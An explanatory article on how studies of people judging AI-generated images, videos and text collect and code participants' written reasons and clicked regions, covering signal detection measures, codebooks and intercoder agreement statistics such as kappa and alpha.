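# Written reasons and clicked regions as evidence of how people judge AI-generated content

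## What do these studies ask people to write and click?

A labelling study is an experiment in which people decide whether each of a set of items, such as photographs, video clips, songs or pieces of text, was generated by AI or came from a person or a camera. The answer for one item is called the verdict. Researchers run these studies mainly to find out how often people are right, and they need only the verdicts for that. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), for instance, 87 people watched 36 clips, half of them AI-generated, and answered a single question after each clip about whether it was real or AI.

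Many researchers also ask participants what gave the AI items away. Participants write a sentence, tick a box or click on the part of the picture that they say decided their verdict. The researchers sort and count these answers, and often report the counts as the cues people used. A cue is any feature of an item that could affect the verdict in either direction, such as a sixth finger that suggests AI or motion blur that makes a snapshot look genuine. A tell is a cue that someone takes as a sign of AI. A stated cue is one that the participant names, ticks or clicks on. Most of the difficulty in interpreting these studies is in working out whether the stated cues had anything to do with the verdict.

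### One trial from start to finish

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US government intelligence analysts. The analysts viewed one image at a time on a desktop screen, with no time limit and the option to zoom in. They chose "Real" or "AI-generated" beneath each image and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Analysts who chose "AI-generated" could then explain why in an optional text field. They could also report having seen the image before, in which case the researchers dropped the trial. The analysts averaged 27 seconds per image and judged about 80 images each.

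The 32 analysts gave 2,544 verdicts, but only 24 of them wrote comments. They wrote 365 in total, about one for every seven verdicts. Analysts were not asked to explain their verdict when they judged an image to be real.

### The forms of the request

Open text lets people give any reason for their judgement, including a feeling they can't explain. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025) showed each of 104 German-speaking adults 50 pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Participants gave a verdict on each picture, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and could write why a picture looked AI-generated. The 5,200 verdicts yielded 511 comments for analysis. These mentioned reasons 576 times, and 48 of those mentions were of a feeling that something was off, with no specific cause. The 511 exclude comments on real photographs, although those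 would show which supposed signs of AI generation also appear in real pictures.

The time between a participant's verdict and their written reason varies between studies. In *FakeParts* (2025), a study of partly or wholly faked videos, participants saw a prompt for a short explanation only after submitting their verdict. The delay was much longer in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), where participants held a live call with an AI agent, learned afterwards that it had been an AI, and then answered what cues had given it away, if they had realised. By then they could reinterpret the whole call knowing the answer. One participant who took over five minutes to realise nevertheless wrote that the mouth and face had given it away "from the very beginning".

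When participants pick their reasons from a fixed list of tags, researchers can count the answers without having to interpret free text. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 people without forensic training 20 photographs each, of things that come up in consumer disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Participants chose "Real", "Synthetic" or "Unsure", rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and picked one to three of ten tags. They could also add a sentence in their own words, and did so in 57.9% of trials. Eight of the ten tags describe faults, such as inconsistent lighting or abnormal text. Only the other two, "Looks like a real photo" and a tag for intuition, suit someone who thinks the photograph is real.

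Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, used a list of 14 reasons in a study of 192 participants. The list applied only to "AI" verdicts. Participants who gave that verdict had to choose one reason from the list just before rating their confidence.

A checklist at the end of the session takes less time, but it doesn't record which item each reason applies to. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people each judged 20 portraits and then ticked the cues they had used, with an optional field for cues not on the list. Texture, a painting-like look and intuition were the most common choices. Because each person filled in the checklist once for all 20 portraits, a tick for "texture" can't be matched to a particular portrait, or to correct or incorrect verdicts.

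Clicks tie the answer to a place in the image. *Human vs. AI* (Moeßner and Adel, 2024) asked 200 participants for a verdict, then how certain they were, and then whether a specific area had influenced them. Only those who said yes saw a 3-by-3 grid over the picture and marked the squares that had mattered. Participants attributed 48.78% of their decisions to a general impression and 45.16% to particular areas, and were unsure about the rest. A click map, which adds up where participants clicked, therefore leaves out the decisions based on a general impression.

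Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, left out both the verdict and that intermediate question. Their 100 participants saw only AI-generated images, marked one or two points in each where they believed AI had left traces, and explained their choices in writing. The instructions presupposed that there were traces to find.

Drawing regions takes the most work, and the annotators who do it tend to be hired or trained for the job. In *Learning Human-Perceived Fakeness in AI-Generated Videos via Multimodal LLMs*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had expert annotators go through 3,318 AI-generated videos frame by frame. The annotators drew boxes around whatever looked wrong and marked when it began and ended. They also wrote an explanation for 62.7% of the faults. They were not asked to judge whether each video was real or AI-generated, though for 6.0% of the videos they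 could not tell whether AI had made them.

In all of these studies, people give their reason after the verdict or give no verdict at all. Psychologists call a reason given after the verdict a retrospective report, and one given while people are still judging a concurrent report. The distinction is slightly less clear in practice, because the analysts in the study by Kamali and colleagues saw the verdict buttons and the text field together, and from the second item on, any participant knows that the question is coming.

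The reasons also mostly explain "AI" verdicts, and several of these studies ask people to explain only those. Tan and colleagues asked for reasons after every verdict, and *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) also includes reasons for thinking a post was made by a human as well as reasons for thinking it was made by AI.

### Stated, present, diagnostic, used

Suppose a participant looks at a portrait of a woman, answers "AI" and writes "the earrings don't match". A coder using a list of categories files the comment under "accessories", and it ends up in a chart of the cues people used to spot AI faces. The chart can conflate four claims about the earrings, but the comment establishes only that the participant stated the cue.

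Someone has to look at the picture to determine whether the cue was present. The woman may be wearing two identical hoops that the camera caught at different angles, or her hair may cover one ear. Tan and colleagues partly addressed this by coding whether each written reason mentioned a detail that one could check against the image.

A cue is diagnostic if it is more common in AI items than in real ones, or the reverse. Suppose the earrings differ in 12 of every 100 AI portraits and in 3 of every 100 real ones. With equal numbers of both kinds, four in five portraits with mismatched earrings are AI, so the mismatch helps identify AI portraits. If the rate is 3 in 100 for both kinds, the mismatch is still visible but does not help the viewer tell them apart. No single comment contains these rates, and they can change with the next image generator.

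A cue counts as used if changing it would change at least some verdicts, or their probability. A researcher could test this by retouching only the earrings in the portrait so that they match, then showing the original and the retouched version to separate groups. If 70% answer "AI" to the original and 55% to the retouched version, the mismatched earrings influenced some verdicts. If both versions get 70%, the participant may well have decided based on the skin, or on a vague feeling, and noticed the earrings while looking for something to write. Even a clear difference would describe viewers in general, so it wouldn't show whether this participant relied on the earrings.

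Participants in the study by Tan and colleagues called 51.3% of the real receipts synthetic, and their written reasons pointed to creases, warped paper and crooked text. The creases were there, but they were no sign of AI, since thermal paper creases and many real receipts have them. Tan and colleagues conclude that such imperfections caused the errors, which is plausible, but nobody tested this by showing participants the same receipts without the creases.

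Published conclusions often treat the cues people state as cues that reveal AI-generated content, or as cues people actually used. In *Analysis of Human Perception in Distinguishing Real and AI-Generated Faces* (2024), participants ticked "background" most often on a checklist at the end, followed by hair, ears and teeth. The paper treats these answers as evidence of where AI images look fake when it concludes that they look real in most facial features but still need work on details outside the face. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) coded 317 comments from 140 listeners to AI and human-made music, and describes the cues they stated as cues they "employ". Kim and Kim are more careful, noting that their checklist captured which cues people endorsed but could not show how faithfully people had applied them.

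Some stated cues are verdict markers, meaning they mainly follow the participant's answer. In the study by Moeßner and Adel, participants named a specific area for 65.28% of the AI images they correctly called AI and for 63.31% of the real photographs they wrongly called AI. Naming an area went with answering "AI", whether or not the answer was correct.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The percentage of correct verdicts mixes two things: how well a judge separates AI items from real ones, and which answer the judge leans towards. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, pulls them apart. It starts from two shares. The hit rate is the share of AI items that the judge calls AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real items that the judge calls AI. Sensitivity (*d′*) and criterion (*c*) follow from these, in the form that Kamali and colleagues give:

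*d′* = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

Z converts a share into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1, and 16% becomes about −1.

Suppose Anna and Ben each judge 100 AI portraits and 100 real ones. Anna says "AI" to 84 of the AI portraits and 50 of the real ones. Ben says "AI" to 50 of the AI portraits and 16 of the real ones. Both get 134 of 200 right, and both have a sensitivity of 1 (1 − 0 for Anna, 0 − (−1) for Ben). Anna's criterion is −0.5, a lean towards "AI", and Ben's is +0.5, a lean towards "real". In a study that asks for reasons only after an "AI" verdict, Anna could give 134 reasons and Ben 66. Anna would seem to notice about twice as many signs of AI, although 50 of her reasons would be about real portraits.

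An average can hide leanings of this kind. The pooled hit rate of 65.4% and false-alarm rate of 35.8% from Tan and colleagues give a sensitivity of about 0.76 and a criterion of almost exactly zero. But the same participants tended to suspect receipts (criterion about −0.29) and to trust photographs of damaged electronics (about +0.16).

### What the answers are for

One use is to advise the public. Högemann and colleagues hope that knowing which cues people associate with AI images can inform media-literacy programmes, and they want to offer practical strategies for raising public awareness. Such advice is only as useful as its cues are reliable, and cues can become less reliable. Their participants recognised just 29% of the images from one generator, FLUX.1-dev, and comments on those images seldom mentioned the classic faults in shadows, perspective or reflections.

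Halfway through their experiment, Kamali and colleagues gave the analysts a 30-minute course on the typical faults of AI images, with 50 AI-generated examples and seven real ones. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%. Sensitivity, the ability to tell AI-generated images from real ones, rose by 0.36. There was no statistically reliable change in criterion, the general tendency to call images AI-generated, so the analysts had not simply become more suspicious.

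Kamali and colleagues used the analysts' comments to explain the gain in accuracy. The share of comments that mentioned anatomy fell from 58.4% before the course to 43.5% after it, while accuracy improved most on portraits, by 39.8 points. They suggest that the analysts at first relied on hands and body proportions, which close-up portraits mostly do not show, and that the course taught them to look at skin texture and other features of style. They rightly call this speculation, since it assumes that the analysts based their judgments on the features they wrote about.

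The greatest demand for written reasons and marked regions now comes from people who build detectors that output explanations with their labels. *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which each entry must label an image real or fake and give two explanations, a detailed one for technical users and a simple one for everybody else. The images come from *XPlainVerse* (2026), for which 12 annotators described the visible signs of manipulation in 2,000 fake images. The annotators saw the real version of each image beside the fake. Their instructions were to rely on the fake itself, but a person who can compare the two will find things that an ordinary viewer would miss.

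Fu and colleagues trained a model on their annotators' boxes, timestamps and explanations to mimic human judgements. It scored 70.2% on a combined measure of classifying the video and explaining and locating the fault, against 35.5% for GPT-5, a leading model at the time. *Skyra* (2025) uses training text that is further removed from people's actual judgements. Annotators list the faults in a fake video, and a language model rewrites the list as a first-person account. It is instructed to include every fault in order of appearance, using phrases such as "First, I noticed...". The detector then trains on these accounts of finding the faults, which no viewer actually gave.

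## How did one study turn written reasons and clicks into counts of tells used?

Counting tells requires deciding what each sentence and each click refers to. In *Testing human ability to detect 'deepfake' images of human faces*, Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2023) collected a written reason and clicks for every image and coded both against a list of ten tells. They had shown the same list to about half of their participants beforehand. Comparing the two halves shows how seeing the list affected the counts.

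### The task and the four groups

The 280 participants each judged 20 portraits, one at a time. A web application drew the portraits at random from 50 real photographs and 50 faces made by StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN) from 2020. GANs are an older kind of image generator, trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real. Bray and colleagues did not filter out faces with rendering errors. They had criticised an earlier experiment by Nightingale and Farid, in which people were taught to spot such errors and then tested on faces chosen for having no obvious ones. Participants did not know how many faces they would see or how many would be fake.

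What people saw before the task depended on their group:

- The control group (72 people) ranked and wrote greetings and thank-you messages, a filler task that had nothing to do with faces.
- The familiarisation group (65 people) looked at 20 StyleGAN2 faces.
- The one-time advice group (82 people) read the list of ten "tell-tale signs", which included asymmetric earrings, asymmetric glasses, strange clothing fabric, colour bleeding in from the background, and accessories that don't make sense.
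- The last group (61 people) got the same advice and then reminders of it.

People in the advice groups also knew they would be quizzed. Their list came with 20 example faces, which the researchers had picked for showing the signs, according to a public description of the image set, Papers with Code's *Selection from FFHQ & StyleGAN2:FFHQ* (2022).

For each portrait, participants answered "AI-generated" or "real", rated their confidence on a nine-point scale and explained their reasoning in a text field. A ten-by-ten grid then appeared over the picture, and they clicked the parts that had influenced them. Each square was 72 pixels wide and covered 1% of the picture. Participants completed all these steps whether they had answered "AI-generated" or "real".

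### From answers to codes

The researchers coded the text by hand in NVivo, a program for sorting qualitative data, using the ten tells on the advice list as their codebook. If someone wrote that the background was impossible, the answer counted towards "Background: Impossible Location".

This rule favours people who have read the list. A participant from an advice group who writes "asymmetric earrings" has used the codebook's words. A control participant who noticed the same earrings might write "something odd about her ears", and the coder would have to guess whether that belongs under earrings, accessories or nothing on the list. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from how easily their answers fit the categories.

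Coding clicks takes more guesswork because a click gives only a location. When a participant clicked on a part of the image that clearly included one of the tells, the coder recorded that tell. If a participant clicks on the square around the left ear in an AI portrait with mismatched earrings, coding this as "asymmetric earrings" assumes that the participant compared the two earrings and that the click refers to the mismatch, not to the earlobe, hair or background in the same square. Some clicks will also land on a tell by chance.

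The rule also treats real and AI portraits differently. Suppose the same participant clicks on an earring in a real photograph, wrongly believing that the pair doesn't match. The coder sees a matching pair and records no tell. The coder therefore leaves out mistaken suspicions about real photographs, but may record a tell when a participant clicked on an AI portrait for some other reason. This would make each tell appear more reliable than it was for the participants. The published counts combine text and clicks, so readers can't work out how large this effect is.

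Bray and colleagues report no second coder and no measure of intercoder agreement. But the 100 test portraits are public, so other researchers could at least check which portraits contain each tell.

The counts also leave out about half of the answers. Everyone gave reasons for both kinds of verdict, but the published figures on tells cover only portraits that participants labelled as AI. Based on the group averages, those account for about 2,730 of the 5,600 verdicts. The other answers could show how often people noticed odd earrings and still decided the photograph was real.

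### Accuracy and the lean towards "AI"

Participants were right 62% of the time overall. Accuracy on individual portraits ranged from 30% to 85%, and on one portrait in five most people were wrong.

| Group | Correct on AI faces | Correct on real faces | Correct overall | "AI" answers out of 20 | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 51.8% | 68.4% | 59.7% | 8.4 | 0.52 | +0.22 |
| Familiarisation | 62.0% | 59.6% | 60.5% | 10.2 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
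| One-time advice | 62.3% | 65.8% | 64.2% | 9.7 | 0.72 | +0.05 |
| Advice with reminders | 69.1% | 60.5% | 64.3% | 10.9 | 0.76 | −0.12 |

The last two columns show sensitivity and criterion calculated from the group averages. Bray and colleagues calculated *d′* for each participant separately, so their values will differ somewhat.

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they did differ in how often they answered "AI". Participants saw about ten AI faces on average, but the control group gave only 8.4 "AI" answers, significantly fewer than the other groups. People who had seen examples or advice caught more of the AI faces but, to varying degrees, also made more mistakes on real ones. Bray and colleagues conclude that the advice groups "appear to have simply labelled more items as deepfakes", their term for the AI faces.

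That may be slightly too strong. The test on *d′* gave F(3, 276) = 2.46, with a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a moderate effect and acknowledge that they could have missed a small one. In the table, sensitivity is about 0.2 higher in the advice groups than in the control group. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the advice helped.

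### A score for each tell

The advice groups named the listed tells more often than the control and familiarisation groups did. Across all groups, the tells came up more often in correct "AI" verdicts than in wrong ones, although they were common in both.

Some tells were much more reliable than others. Asymmetric earrings had about eight correct detections for every false one. The ratio was 5.17 for strange clothing fabric, 4.36 for asymmetric glasses and 2.07 for colour bleeding in from the background. People who had received the advice named one of these four tells in 27% of their responses. The tell that people named most often, accessories that don't make sense, had almost as many false detections as correct ones.

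Participants answered "AI" to 61.0% of the AI faces and 36.1% of the real ones, so they gave about 1.7 right "AI" answers for each wrong one. This is the baseline for the ratios, because a tell that people mentioned at random would get the same 1.7. Colour bleeding is barely above the baseline. The accessories tell is below it, which means that people who gave that reason for answering "AI" were wrong more often than usual.

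The ratio for earrings is far above the baseline, but it may rest on only a few portraits. With 5,600 verdicts on 100 portraits, about 56 people saw each one, so two or three AI faces with obviously mismatched earrings could have produced dozens of correct detections. The coding of clicks could have raised the ratio further. It is still reasonable to think that mismatched earrings were diagnostic for StyleGAN2 faces, since a 2026 annotation of such faces also found them in most of the portraits with earrings. The ratio can't show how many verdicts the earrings changed.

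### Did people use the tells they named?

Bray and colleagues describe the counts as participants' use of the tells. The simplest explanation for the higher counts in the advice groups is that participants looked for the listed tells, found some and based their answers on them. The advice groups' somewhat higher sensitivity and the strong record of earrings as a tell both fit this explanation.

The lack of a significant gain in sensitivity is weak evidence that people didn't use the tells, because a cue can also change verdicts for the worse. If people inspect every necklace and hair clip for something that makes no sense, they will find it in real photographs too, and answer "AI" to those as well. The tell would then be changing their verdicts without improving *d′*. If this happened, we would expect the accessories tell to have a poor record, as it does.

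But the advice could also have changed only how participants worded their reasons. A participant might feel that a face is wrong, answer "AI" just as they would have without the advice, and then remember a phrase from the list when the text field appears. The conditions encouraged this, because participants expected a quiz, some had reminders, and only 9% of the whole sample spoke English as their first language. Bray and colleagues found the written answers fluent, but even a fluent writer may prefer a ready-made phrase after fifteen portraits.

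The confidence ratings are equally consistent with people using the tells and with people only borrowing the wording of the advice. When people in the control group answered "AI", their average confidence was 5.9. In the one-time advice group it was 7.0, about the same as that group's average for "real" answers. People given the advice may have felt surer because they had found a tell, or because they now had a name for their suspicion.

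The advice may also have made people more suspicious in general. They would then answer "AI" more often and have more occasions to name a tell. The familiarisation group, which saw 20 AI faces but no list of tells, shifted towards answering "AI" about as much as the advice groups did, with almost no change in sensitivity. But its members named the listed tells less often, so suspicion alone doesn't explain why the advice groups named so many.

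The list must account for much of the extra naming, but the experiment can't show how much of that effect came from changing what participants looked for and how much from giving them words to describe it. Another group could have helped separate the two by giving their verdict first and seeing the list only when they reached the text field. If they named the listed tells as often as the advice groups did, the list would be supplying words for judgements already made. Testing whether people use a particular tell would still require retouched portraits. Bray and colleagues suggest testing edited images, but their aim is to find out whether an attacker could defeat the advice this way.

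### Reported tells as proof of attention

Bray and colleagues also use the reported tells to check that people paid attention. They argue that inattention is unlikely to explain the weak effect of the advice, because the advice groups named the listed tells more often than the control group. This is good evidence that those groups read the list, but weaker evidence that they paid attention to the faces, because a person could read the advice carefully, glance at each portrait and write "strange clothing fabric".

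Their other evidence of effort is that participants took an average of 78 seconds per decision, or 26 minutes for all 20 portraits. Each decision came with a confidence rating, a written explanation and a round of clicking. The 78 seconds may include all of these, whereas a timer that stopped at the verdict would measure how long people looked. The intelligence analysts tested by Kamali and colleagues averaged 27 seconds per image when comments were optional. The images and the people differ too much for a strict comparison, but typing could easily take up a large part of the 78 seconds.

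### Other studies that supply a list

The same pattern appears with video. In *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes*, Somoray and Miller gave a randomly chosen group of their 454 participants a list of visual cues, such as overly smooth skin, then showed all participants ten real and ten deepfake videos. Participants identified about 12 of the 20 videos correctly. According to a James Cook University press release, the list changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence.

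Somoray and Miller also worked on *Spotting fakes* (Holmes, Somoray and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments. In the first, 391 people judged videos and then described their approach. Those who had received detection strategies mentioned skin texture and facial movements more often, while the control group more often mentioned gut feeling and body language. The two groups were equally accurate, at about 61%. The researchers conclude that the strategies shifted people's attention, but their evidence is what people wrote, which would also change if people had only learned new terms. The second experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 people, which could have provided an independent check. However, none of them had received the strategies, so the recordings can't show whether the strategies changed where people looked.

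Lie detection has a similar problem. In *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training*, older adults trained to watch faces reported relying on facial expressions more than an untrained group did. Those trained to listen for verbal signs reported relying less on eye movements and more on how speakers restated their views and details. Reported cues also correlated with accuracy, so the training may have changed more than the words people used to explain their judgements, but a correlation can't show which cues changed the judgements themselves.

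Kamali and colleagues are more cautious about the change in their analysts' comments. After the 30-minute course, the share of comments that mentioned functional faults, such as malformed text and implausible objects, rose from 29.6% to 39.1%, and the share that mentioned stylistic faults, such as waxy textures, rose from 12.8% to 20.0%. The share that named a concrete cue instead of a general impression rose from 33.2% to 41.7%. The researchers call the rise in functional and stylistic mentions "consistent with broader vocabulary use", and they warn that the confidence intervals overlap and that a language model did the coding.

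The analysts became better at telling real images from AI ones, but the people Holmes and colleagues tested did not. Both groups' written reasons came to resemble the lesson, so this resemblance doesn't reliably show whether a lesson has improved anyone's judgement.

### What people learn to look for now

The tells on the 2023 list are specific to one generator, and several have since disappeared from newer ones. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 100 portraits from each of five generators and had annotators record the visible faults in each portrait. The generators were three GANs, including StyleGAN2; Stable Diffusion 3.5, which forms an image by gradually removing noise; and the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-5 as of the second half of 2025. The table gives some results for three of the generators.

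| Fault | StyleGAN2 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right earrings differ | over 50% | 20–50% | none |
| Left and right sides of glasses differ | over 50% | none | none |
| Clothing has an abnormal shape | 20–50% | 1–20% | none |
| Skin is overly smooth | none | over 50% | 1–20% |
| Whole image looks too perfect | none | over 50% | over 50% |

The figures for earrings and glasses are shares of the portraits that include them. In the study by Bray and colleagues, annotators found faults least often in earrings, clothing and glasses, and found none in these features in the GPT-5 portraits. Someone who still checks for mismatched earrings may take a matching pair as a sign that a portrait is real.

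These rates have two weaknesses. Each of the five annotators labelled portraits from only one generator, so a difference between generators may partly be a difference between annotators, although one of the researchers reviewed all the labels. The rates also cover only AI portraits, so they don't show which faults distinguish AI portraits from real photographs. A retouched studio portrait, for example, can also look too perfect. Guo and colleagues examined 500 real photographs when they drew up their categories, but they give no rates for them.

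Guo and colleagues built training from the categories and tested it on 524 people. Each person judged portraits from one generator before and after taking a course, which was either on all five generators or a shorter one on just that generator. Both courses consisted of a video and practice questions with explained answers. The training encouraged people to examine the background and overall style first, then zoom in on the face and accessories.

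For single portraits from GPT-5, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 93.9% with the specific course, but only from 75.1% to 75.7% with the general one. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the general course lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 81.2%. The general course also led people to call more real photographs fake for three of the five generators, while the specific courses did not significantly increase this mistake. Guo and colleagues suggest that overly broad training can lead people to treat a few common faults as general signs of AI. Everyone in the experiment received some training, so part of the improvement may come from practice. The gains seem to last. When 342 people returned five months later, none of the 20 comparisons showed a significant decline. Those comparisons reused the same images, but the returning participants did similarly well on new ones.

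StyleGAN2's portraits remained the hardest to identify. Before training, people judged 57% of single portraits correctly for StyleGAN2, compared with almost 89% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. StyleGAN2's old tells are of little use against newer generators, but people without training still rarely recognize its faces as fake.

After the second test, Guo and colleagues asked people to tick "the main clues you now look for". The options were background problems, unnatural hair, unnatural facial skin, accessory rendering anomalies and an overly perfect style, plus a field for anything else. All five listed clues come from the categories that the training drew on. Between 63% and 72% of people ticked each one, an average of 3.4 per person. The paper presents the results as the faults that people relied on during the tests, and notes that they are "aligned with" its own categories, but the choice of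 options made any other result unlikely. The researchers didn't ask this question before the training, so there are no earlier answers to compare.

The accessories option could be used to check these answers. The annotators found no faulty earrings, clothing or glasses in their sample of GPT-5 portraits, yet 68.3% of all respondents ticked accessories as a clue. The published figures don't separate out the 95 people who judged GPT-5 portraits, but anyone could do so with the data Guo and colleagues have released. If those 95 ticked accessories about as often as the people who judged StyleGAN2 faces, their ticks would mostly reflect the lesson, since the GPT-5 portraits they saw probably had few or no such faults.

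## How are written reasons coded, and how far can the codes be trusted?

Someone has to decide which sentences are about texture before a study can report that 30% of written reasons mention it. A codebook lists the categories and the rules for applying them. A coder is a person or program that applies the codebook.

### From sentences to codes

Coding starts with choosing which responses to include. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) studied 863 Amazon reviews that gave bestselling books one to three stars. Unlike participants in a labelling study, the reviewers had not been asked who or what wrote the books, but some volunteered that they suspected AI and explained why. A language model scored each review from 1 to 10 for how strongly it expressed that suspicion. Only the 38 reviews that scored 5 or more were coded, so the results leave out suspicions that scored lower.

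Coders then split each response into mentions, which are the separate reasons it contains. One comment in the study by Högemann and colleagues reads "Serious errors in things such as proportion, sharpness, shape, etc.", which contains at least three mentions. The study counted 576 mentions in 511 comments, so at least 446 comments gave a single reason. Counting mentions instead of comments gives more weight to people who list many faults. It also changes the percentages slightly. For example, the 48 comments about a vague feeling make up 9.4% of the comments but 8.3% of the mentions.

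The categories can come from an earlier list or from the responses themselves. Högemann and colleagues took theirs from earlier work on faults in AI images: geometry, physics, stylistic artefacts, semantics and logic, and intuition. Reusing a list makes studies easier to compare, but coders may have to put new observations into categories that don't fit them. In several comments on the pictures from FLUX.1-dev, the hardest generator to spot, people complained that things looked too perfect, and none of the five categories is about perfection.

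Dibia instead read the flagged reviews and grouped the recurring justifications into eight codes, including prose style, shallow content and an author who doesn't seem to exist. Codes drawn from one set of reviews may fit the next set less well. Tan and colleagues combined the two methods, starting with the ten tags their participants could pick and adding three codes after reading a pilot sample of 200 reasons.

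A codebook also needs a rule for responses that fit several categories. Tan and colleagues allowed up to three main codes per reason. Dibia gave each review one primary code and added secondary codes where they applied. Eight reviews cited both prose style and shallow content. Counting only the primary codes (eight for prose style, seven for shallow content) would miss this overlap and make the two look like rival explanations.

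Ideally, coders don't know whether the item was AI-generated, what the participant answered or, in a training study, whether the comment came before or after the lesson. If a participant writes "odd hand", a coder who knows the picture is AI-generated may code the comment as "anatomical fault", while one who knows it is a real photograph may code it as "unclear". Anatomical faults would then seem more common in comments on AI pictures, even if participants had written the same words about AI pictures and real photographs.

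It is easy to hide from coders whether an item is AI-generated if they work only from text. It was much harder under the click rule of Bray and colleagues, which required coders to look for the tell in the picture. The choice of responses can also reveal an item's origin. Högemann and colleagues coded only comments on AI-generated pictures, so anyone who knew the design knew that every item was AI-generated. The participant's verdict is harder to hide than the item's origin, because people often state it in their reason ("too smooth to be real").

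Finally, two people code the same responses independently, compare their results and settle the disagreements. Högemann and colleagues did this for about 100 comments, roughly a fifth of the total. The two coders then refined their definitions and divided up the remaining comments, so only one person coded each of those. Longer comments that fitted several categories caused most of the difficulty.

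### Kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of intercoder agreement is the percentage of responses to which both coders gave the same code. It is misleading when a code is rare, because two coders who almost never use it will agree almost all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two coders read 100 reasons and decide whether each one mentions lighting:

| | Coder B: present | Coder B: absent |
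|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: present** | 20 | 5 |
| **Coder A: absent** | 5 | 70 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 reasons, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each coder found lighting in 25 reasons. If they had handed out those codes at random, both would have said "present" in 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 of cases and "absent" in 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.625. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved:

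κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.73

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Now suppose lighting is rarer. Both coders find it in 2 reasons, neither finds it in 88, and each coder alone finds it in another 5. Observed agreement is still 0.90, but chance agreement rises to 0.87 and kappa falls to about 0.23. Of the 12 reasons that at least one coder marked, both marked only 2. Many cues are this rare, so each code needs its own agreement figure.

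Krippendorff's alpha similarly compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It can also handle more than two coders, missing codes and numerical ratings. In the first example, it is also about 0.73. Högemann and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86. Researchers should calculate such a figure before the coders discuss their disagreements, because afterwards it would partly measure how well they had negotiated.

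A single agreement figure for a whole codebook can hide low agreement on its harder items. In *The Impostor is Among Us*, Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether AI or a human expert had written short profiles of fictional users (personas). Before the experiment, two researchers coded the profiles, reaching alphas of 0.88 for the human-written ones and 0.95 for the AI-generated ones. The paper treats 0.80 or above as high agreement. But the coding sheet covered the character's age and gender and the word count, as well as whether the character seemed believable or stereotypical. Careful coders will rarely disagree about an age, so if the alphas cover the whole sheet, they could be high even if the coders often disagreed about stereotypes.

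Even a perfect kappa for every code would show only that the coders read the words and applied the codebook in the same way. If a participant writes "the shadows are wrong", both coders will choose "physics", even if the shadows were fine or the participant decided because of the sky and mentioned the shadows afterwards. Counts mean little without agreement between coders, but extra coding cannot show whether the shadows affected the participant's verdict.

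### One model, two models and a word list

Hand-coding thousands of reasons takes weeks, and three studies from 2026 used software instead.

Tan and colleagues used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to code all 7,173 of their reasons. People wrote 1,574 of these, and four AI models that had judged the same images wrote the other 5,599. The coder came from a different model family to avoid favouring any of the four. The three codes Tan and colleagues had added were for stock phrases such as "no AI artifacts visible", appeals to personal or professional knowledge, and explicit hedging. The coder also marked details that one could check against the image, and recorded whether a reason's cues pointed towards "real", "synthetic", both or neither. Recording the direction is useful because people can cite the same feature, such as a crease in a receipt, for either answer.

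The stock-phrase code applied to 96% of the reasons that GPT-5.1 gave for calling an image real, 79% of those from Qwen3-VL and 45% of those from each of two Gemini models, but only 14% of those from people. The code's boundary is blurry, though. One example of stock phrasing describes a "physically consistent metal hanger with appropriate shadows against the wall". Anyone can check a picture for a hanger and its shadow, so another coder might have called this a concrete observation. With a single coder, we can't tell how often such disagreements would have occurred. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and add that a model used as a coder may share the blind spots of the models whose reasons it codes.

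Language and instructions also complicate the comparison between people and models. Participants wrote 98% of the human reasons in Chinese, and the analysis used English translations. Translation can easily change how hesitant a remark sounds, which matters for codes such as hedging and intuition. The models had to give a reason every time, while people could leave the field blank. The models' instructions also described them as experts at analysing images, so it is not surprising that they rarely wrote that something just felt wrong.

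Since the codebook grew out of the participants' own tags, researchers could easily check the model's code for each written reason against the tag the participant chose. The two wouldn't always match, since people can tick one thing and write about another, but a code that hardly ever matched the corresponding tag would be suspect.

Dibia had two models, GPT-5.2 and Grok-4-1, code the flagged reviews independently. Both coded two of the 38 as making no claim about AI, which left 36. The models chose the same primary code for 30 of these, giving a kappa of 0.801. With so few reviews, the margin of error around kappa spans roughly 0.66 to 0.95.

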